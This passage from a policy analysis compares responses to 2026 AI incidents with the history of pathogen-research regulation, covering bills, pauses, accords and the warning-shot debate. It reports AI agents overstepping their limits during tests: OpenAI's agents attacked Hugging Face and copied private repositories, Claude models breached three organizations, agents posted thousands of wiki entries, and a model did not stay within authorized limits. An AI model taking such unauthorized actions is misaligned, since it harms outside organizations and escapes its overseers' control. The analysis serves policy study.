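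The agents copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, gained access to some internal data, and used accounts on four other services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on the company's own customer data. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the immediate consequences limited but noted that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. As at Three Mile Island, there was no visible damage to photograph. The incident still got plenty of attention. The day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) described "a wave of concern throughout the AI world".

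The incident meets Birkland's criterion of simultaneous knowledge better than most laboratory accidents do. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public the next day, while the loose hose in Wisconsin took more than three years to become public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so OpenAI had little time to prepare an explanation.

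OpenAI controlled most of the evidence for the later explanations. The outside investigators spent six days at its offices. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. But it also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some editing decisions. A university investigating its own laboratory has a similar conflict of interest, although METR's involvement made this investigation more independent than most university investigations of that kind.

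### From unknown attacker to respected company

Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. For a few days, the attacker could have been a criminal, and a legislator could have treated the case much like the 1995 plague order. Then the attacker turned out to be OpenAI, a well-known company, running a safety test. Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so the most obvious victim did not call for punishing it.

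People then disagreed about what had gone wrong. Many news outlets said the models had "gone rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objecting that this language confuses autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the models had been given. On her account, the engineers who designed and contained the test were at fault. OpenAI accepted part of the blame and wrote that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

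A more serious accusation came on September 29, when Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relayed a New York Times report that two employees had told top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the Times, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, wanted the management replaced. The warnings make the incident look more like negligence than bad luck, but an executive who ignores a warning is still an insider with lawyers, lobbyists and a legitimate business. The man who ordered plague bacteria for a made-up laboratory was an outsider, which made it much easier for Congress to legislate against him.

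### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. An Associated Press report carried by PBS dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months before the public heard of them. Anthropic apparently had not noticed the incidents, rather than hiding them. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion either.

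These breaches therefore did even less visible harm than the attack on Hugging Face, and their explanation was more mundane. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, which had left internet access available, and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. Such a mistake calls for better checks on test environments, which companies can introduce without a new law.

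More cases soon became public. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says Meta made a similar admission. This resembles 2014, when one accident led CDC to look for others and several became public together.

At least one episode became public because outsiders found it. On September 4, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Calcalist reports that OpenAI also said no established standard governs what companies should disclose. Outsiders can discover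 only incidents that leave traces they can see, so the number of known cases is a minimum, as it is for laboratory exposures.

### A Medicare portal in Australia

In June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public did not learn of it until September. The delay was similar to Anthropic's. The target was more politically sensitive, because most Australians depend on Medicare and can easily imagine a stranger reading their medical records. The portal also belonged to the government, which gave the case some of the closeness to lawmakers that helped the Bioterrorism Act pass after an anthrax letter reached the Senate.

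A hearing followed in Australia, where the government had already issued advice on AI agents. On August 11, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and recommended that a person review and approve what agents do. Officials may have had the July incidents in mind, but they cannot have been responding to public concern about the Medicare case, because the public did not yet know about it.

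### Solutions that were already available

Proposals for mandatory incident reporting predated the incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth explains that an incident counts only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

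Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. They cited the breach, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents within 15 days. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

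The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and the attack began during a structured test. The testing exclusion seems to cover Anthropic's breaches too. This is a good example of Kingdon's coupling, since the attack got people interested in shutdown powers but the bill addressed a different kind of failure. The sponsors could fix the definition, and the attack is still some evidence that companies cannot always control their agents.

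### What companies and governments did

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| From July 21 | OpenAI restricts access to the main model involved and delays training runs | Company pause |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill, still in committee in late November |
| July 30–31 | Anthropic suspends cybersecurity tests | Company pause |
| August 11 | Australian advice on AI agents | Guideline |
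| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Congressional inquiry |
| September 5 | OpenAI promises rules for disclosing incidents | Voluntary commitment |
| September | New California AI laws | State statutes |
| September 28 | News that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company pause |
| September 29 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary commitment |
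| September 30 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an industry-wide investigation | Regulatory inquiry |
| November 19 | House members publish outlines of two AI safety bills | Legislative proposals |

The companies paused their own work before any government required it. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training for two weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records a temporary halt to training at Anthropic as well. Anthropic itself said only that it had paused certain higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses were much shorter than the year-long one that flu researchers began in 2012, but even a short pause can lose an AI company money and competitive position.

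OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. The earlier incidents may have made OpenAI less willing to accept that result, but the tests alone were reason enough to shelve the model.

The investigation by the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is a doubtful example of a response to the Hugging Face attack. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the disclosure can't have prompted it, although it may have given investigators more to ask about. Hawley's inquiry is much more clearly connected, because it specifically concerned the breach.

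On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Legally, it most resembles the voluntary pauses and professional guidelines of the 1970s, though the president's involvement could make leaving embarrassing for a company.

### State laws and the order of events

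Several states have AI safety statutes, but most were enacted too early to be consequences of the incidents. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are older. These laws are evidence that legislatures can regulate AI companies without a prominent accident, much as Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA before anyone had been harmed.

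The laws that California passed in September 2026 are harder to match to the pattern. They came after both companies' disclosures, but California legislators normally have to introduce bills by February and finish voting on them by the end of August. The incidents are therefore unlikely to have put the subject on the agenda. The incidents could have changed some late amendments or votes, or made the governor more willing to sign. Evidence for this could come from comparing the bills as they stood on July 20 with the final texts, and from finding members who changed their minds in August. Without such evidence, California's existing interest in AI regulation is the better explanation.

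Anthropic borrowed language from the California laws for a draft federal bill that it gave to members of Congress, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, the government could ask a federal judge to stop a model only if the model threatened imminent harm above roughly the same thresholds as in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. The draft would also require companies to report major safety incidents, so officials might still learn of harm below the thresholds.

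### How well the pattern fits

The federal responses up to December 1, 2026 fit the pathogen pattern fairly well. The incidents caused no casualties, and there was no criminal outsider to blame. Pauses, inquiries and promises followed, while the main federal safety bills remained in committee or in draft.

The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 133 days had passed since OpenAI's admission. Congress took almost a year to pass a statute after the plague order and about eight months to pass the Bioterrorism Act after the anthrax letters. Most federal bills fail or take longer than a few months, whatever the issue, so almost any theory would predict no statute by December.

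The pattern also included conditions on research money, which the government imposed after the ferret papers and the accidents of 2014. The government has no equivalent hold over AI companies that get most of their money from customers and investors. Federal agencies could write safety requirements into their contracts for AI services, but a company that disliked the terms could give up that business more easily than a university laboratory could give up NIH grants. The White House therefore had to rely on a voluntary accord. Funding conditions often made a statute seem less urgent in pathogen research, but the accord is probably a poorer substitute for one.

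The debate over AI chip sales to China is a better test of why Congress acts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a spying scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strengthened the case for limiting those sales. US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset. By the end of November, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

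The chip proposals had a suspected foreign agent to blame and an urgent bill on a related subject, two advantages that the AI safety bills lacked. The joint explanation from pathogen research would lead us to expect this. But the comparison supports that explanation only modestly, because several of the chip proposals predated the scandal, Nvidia was a powerful opponent, and Congress had not yet passed the restrictions.

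### Whether the window is still open

The midterm election of November 3, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, is the strongest reason to think the window is still open. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before then. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced one of the two legislative outlines released on November 19.

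In Nicole Herweg and colleagues' terms, the incidents had clearly opened, or at least widened, the agenda window. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators of both parties might introduce a bill within days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the draft as imposing a legal duty of care on companies and letting the government block unsafe models. But to open the decision window, supporters need enough votes for a particular text and a president who will sign it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring, another law firm, sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

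It is also uncertain how much the incidents influenced the election. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, but the poll combined two different worries. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that local ballot measures on data centers were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A voter angry about electricity costs may have no opinion about how OpenAI tests its agents.

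The number of proposals could become an obstacle, since windows can close when advocates fail to settle on one. The strictest, according to Landes, are a pair of bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They would pause the training of AI systems above a certain size until a federal review process was working, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. If Congress passed them without an attack or an urgent related bill, that would be strong evidence against the joint explanation, because the bills would make the ordinary work of respected companies a crime. Both were still in committee in November.

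Supporters of milder bills disagree about whether federal law should override stricter state laws, a question that also divided Harvard and Edward Kennedy in 1977. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. She probably wouldn't need his support in a Democratic House, but she would still need President Trump to sign the bill or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

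## What the pattern predicts for future AI incidents

The pattern from pathogen history can be tested on AI policy only if its predictions, and the evidence that would contradict them, are recorded before the next incident. The predictions here follow from the joint explanation of the six pathogen episodes, which is that Congress adds criminal law only when existing powers cannot reach an unpopular outsider and an attack or an urgent bill makes delay difficult. They cover US federal policy, and their timing is loosely based on how long the pathogen responses took.

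| Incident | Expected response | Expected timing | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by a malicious person using AI | Statute with new crimes or longer sentences, perhaps with checks on who may use some models | Two months to a year | No statute after two years, despite a known attacker and an urgent bill |
| Contained failure with no victims | Company pauses, inquiries, voluntary commitments | Days for pauses; about three months for commitments | A federal statute binding AI companies within two years, with no attack in between |
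| Alarming research paper | Authors delay it or omit details; a guideline or review policy | Weeks for the delay; four to six months for a policy | A statute, or a new policy after a paper that no official body opposed |
| Several small failures within weeks | Executive order, safety reviews or contract terms | One to four months | No new federal measure within a year |
| Disaster in which AI's role is disputed | Relief money and rules for the affected industry; AI rules much later | Months for relief; two to five years for AI rules | A binding AI statute within a year, while investigators still disagree |

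### The reasoning behind the predictions

As with the plague order, an attack would probably lead to the strongest law even if it hurt few people. Congress would probably punish users and control access, and mostly let companies decide what to build. A stricter bill, introduced on November 10, would have the National Security Agency evaluate powerful models for up to 60 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. Congress would find it easier to pass longer prison sentences than this bill.

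Two things could weaken the response to an AI-assisted attack. First, the attack might not expose the kind of gap in criminal law that Larry Wayne Harris's case did, because hacking and possessing biological weapons are already crimes. President Trump argued in September that the government has enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Second, the public might not learn quickly that the attacker used AI.

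The test of the prediction about contained failures began with the incidents of July 2026 and runs until July 2028. Bills alone should not count as a response, because members of Congress can introduce them within days of an incident, as they did with the shutdown bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A law requiring companies to report incidents would count against the prediction even if it carried only civil penalties, because no American laboratory accident has led to a comparable federal law.

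The voluntary White House accord has its first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027.

The timing of a research paper matters more than its content, because officials have the most influence before publication, as they did with the ferret papers. An AI company can publish a result on its own website without waiting for a journal, which leaves officials less time to object.

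Several failures together should have more effect than one, as in 2014. But Birkland's work suggests that people get used to frequent events, so a run of monthly incidents might have less effect than the first few. This makes the prediction about clusters the least certain of the five.

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes a hypothetical disaster whose cause is disputed. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. In her scenario, an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Congress could pay for better hospital equipment within months, but AI rules would probably have to wait until people who blamed AI gained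 power, much as the ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research followed the 2024 election.

The prediction about contained failures is the most likely to be right, but its success would prove little because most federal bills fail anyway. The prediction about an attack is a better test because it would be right only if Congress acted and the law covered roughly what was predicted.

### Private money and companies that want rules

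The analogy is weakest on funding, because the government has no research grants to withhold from AI companies. It can partly make up for this by attaching conditions to its contracts. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for the Defense Department to set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. But a company can survive without such contracts, as Anthropic did after the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February.

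However, the executive branch has other ways to restrain a company. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The suspension came before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents cannot explain it. One suspension is not much evidence that officials can readily do this to other companies, but if they can, contained failures might lead to compulsory pauses, and the prediction in the table is too weak.

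AI companies also differ from the biologists of the 1970s, who mostly lobbied against legislation. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the competing FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. The draft would override some state laws on incident reporting, Baker Botts notes. Company support makes a federal statute more likely than the pathogen record suggests, but may also make it weaker.

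Large technology companies may also be easier to blame than university scientists. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to face the same liability as manufacturers of faulty products. Harm to children could put especially strong pressure on Congress to act. In *AI risks are here* (Bracy 2026), Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, says society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Protecting children is a valence issue, meaning that nearly everyone shares the goal, so Congress might pass a strong law against a respected company even if no criminal outsider was involved.

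### China and the two parties

Supporters of AI rules have to answer the argument that regulation would help China, which was much less prominent in the pathogen debates. House Speaker Mike Johnson said an emergency session to regulate AI would mean that "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, describe this as the deciding argument for the White House. Rivalry with China also helps bills that restrict chip sales to the country, so it affects which AI laws are likely to pass more than whether any will.

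*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analyzed 63 federal documents on AI policy from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events they mentioned were what Schiff calls traditional, such as technical advances, victories in games, adoption by industry, and military or geopolitical developments. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests. Since 57 of the documents discussed ethics, agencies evidently considered the harm AI might do but cited few cases of actual harm.

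Schiff's figure doesn't show that accidents had no influence. He defined focusing events much more broadly than Birkland did, did all the coding himself, and studied mostly executive-branch documents. The documents also predate ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026. But they suggest that an AI accident has to compete with a well-established view of AI as a source of national strength.

Party divisions are another obstacle. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes and the president's signature. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the parties now cooperate mostly in crises. He cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the January 6 attack.

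The parties are also divided internally. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for the special session on AI that Johnson opposed. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel because it would reduce their authority.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI often use "warning shot" to mean an incident that makes a larger danger credible. Ten House members from both parties used the term for the 2026 incidents in a letter asking for legislation, writing that "Congress may not receive another warning shot."

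Elmore thinks advocates should not count on such events. In her account, an incident works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her because she already had firm views about what a talking computer would imply, and within months she had changed careers. By contrast, when an Anthropic experiment found deceptive behavior in a model, experts argued about whether it was really the danger they had predicted, and the chance to use it as a warning was lost.

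Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is also skeptical in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, but his concerns are more political. He argues that near-misses rarely make national headlines, and that a cyberattack or epidemic may look ordinary until long after the public has moved on. The first big scandal might also concern a lesser problem, such as a faked video, and politicians would then take positions that are hard to change.

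A comment on Elmore's essay quotes another objection, from the writer Gwern, who argues that nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so anyone who doubts the danger can treat it as a minor fault that engineers have fixed. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near-misses support this argument.

The events of 2026 only partly support these skeptics. Leicht underestimated how much attention a near-miss could get. The attack on Hugging Face made news around the world and appeared in letters and bills in Congress, but no federal safety statute has followed so far.

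Others think warning shots are worth preparing for. A model might try something harmful and fail, because companies replace models often and the models are much better at some tasks than others. Some early writers on AI risk expected no useful warning, because they thought a dangerous system would behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. If the response to an incident could go well or badly, people can improve it by deciding beforehand what different incidents would show. However, advocates waiting for an incident may exaggerate a minor one. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Elmore also wants people to do the work in advance.

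A third view is that politicians don't need a disaster to act, because advanced AI might kill them too. Governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons very early. But COVID-19 also threatened politicians personally, and Congress did not at first try to prevent another pandemic.

### When disasters lead to treaties

A comparison of several well-known crises suggests five conditions that help a warning shot lead to an international agreement:

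- an existing institution that can bring countries together and draft a text
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests favor cooperation
- solutions that are ready to use

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant met these conditions. Fallout reached many countries, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had lawyers and technical experts. Governments agreed on two treaties within five months. The accident at Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to the Montreal Protocol two years later, after a chemical company had developed substitutes for the gases responsible. After COVID-19, countries needed more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement.

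AI does poorly on most of these conditions. No international body has comparable expertise and authority, and the two leading countries are rivals. Investigators could also struggle to tell whether a failure came from the model, the company using it or an attacker. A clear cause probably matters more for a treaty than for a statute, since a majority in Congress can outvote members who dispute the cause, but a country that disputes it can refuse to sign. These conditions are drawn from only a few famous cases, however, and other crises might suggest a different list.

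### Preparing before the window opens

In Kingdon's terms, preparation means having a proposal ready in the policy stream before an event draws attention to the problem. Some of this preparation preceded the 2026 incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on June 25, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

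Better incident reporting could also affect the problem stream, because the public would learn of events sooner than it learned of Anthropic's breaches or the Australian Medicare case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Wei and Heim suggest that companies might have to file a short report soon after discovering a serious AI incident and add details later. If officials published the first report, a company would have less time to prepare its own version of events.

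The rules would need precise thresholds. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if it was encrypted. Some companies reported nothing even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

Publicity can conflict with learning from mistakes. Most incidents are near-misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Staff are more willing to report near-misses if nobody will punish them. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports and removes names, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to impose penalties. The system has received more than two million reports. But only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined a similar system.

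AI may therefore need two reporting systems, a confidential one for near-misses and a public one for serious incidents. The confidential system would mostly produce indicators, like the annual totals of laboratory exposures, and only the public one would be likely to produce focusing events. Wei and Heim discuss learning and accountability, not how issues reach the agenda, so this effect on policy is an inference from Birkland's theory.

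Somebody also has to find out why an incident happened. Wei and Heim think methods for investigating AI incidents are immature. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers, so companies have more reason to cooperate. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to look for systemic failures and use the findings to write regulation. If Congress legislates without such findings, it is more likely to address the wrong problem.

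### Laws that fit the last event

The opposing worry is that prepared advocates will get a bad law passed quickly. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. They suited the previous war, and the German army went around them in 1940. The 2014 funding pause had a related fault, because it restricted experiments that were not involved in that summer's accidents.

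Some AI proposals may have this weakness. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems. Such rules address what went wrong in July but would do little about a criminal who misuses a released model. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner objects instead that much of a bipartisan Senate bill concerns disclosure after an incident, when Congress should be trying to prevent one.

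Leicht also fears that the first law will be the only one. Pathogen history is somewhat more encouraging, since Congress later closed the main gap in the 1996 Act, though only after people had died. A law can also let an agency update its details.

Waiting for a calmer time is also risky because the policy window may close. Arguing about the text of a law before an incident is a better protection against haste. Officials and microbiologists did this in 1999, when they debated a ban on possessing certain pathogens that was similar to the one Congress enacted two years later.
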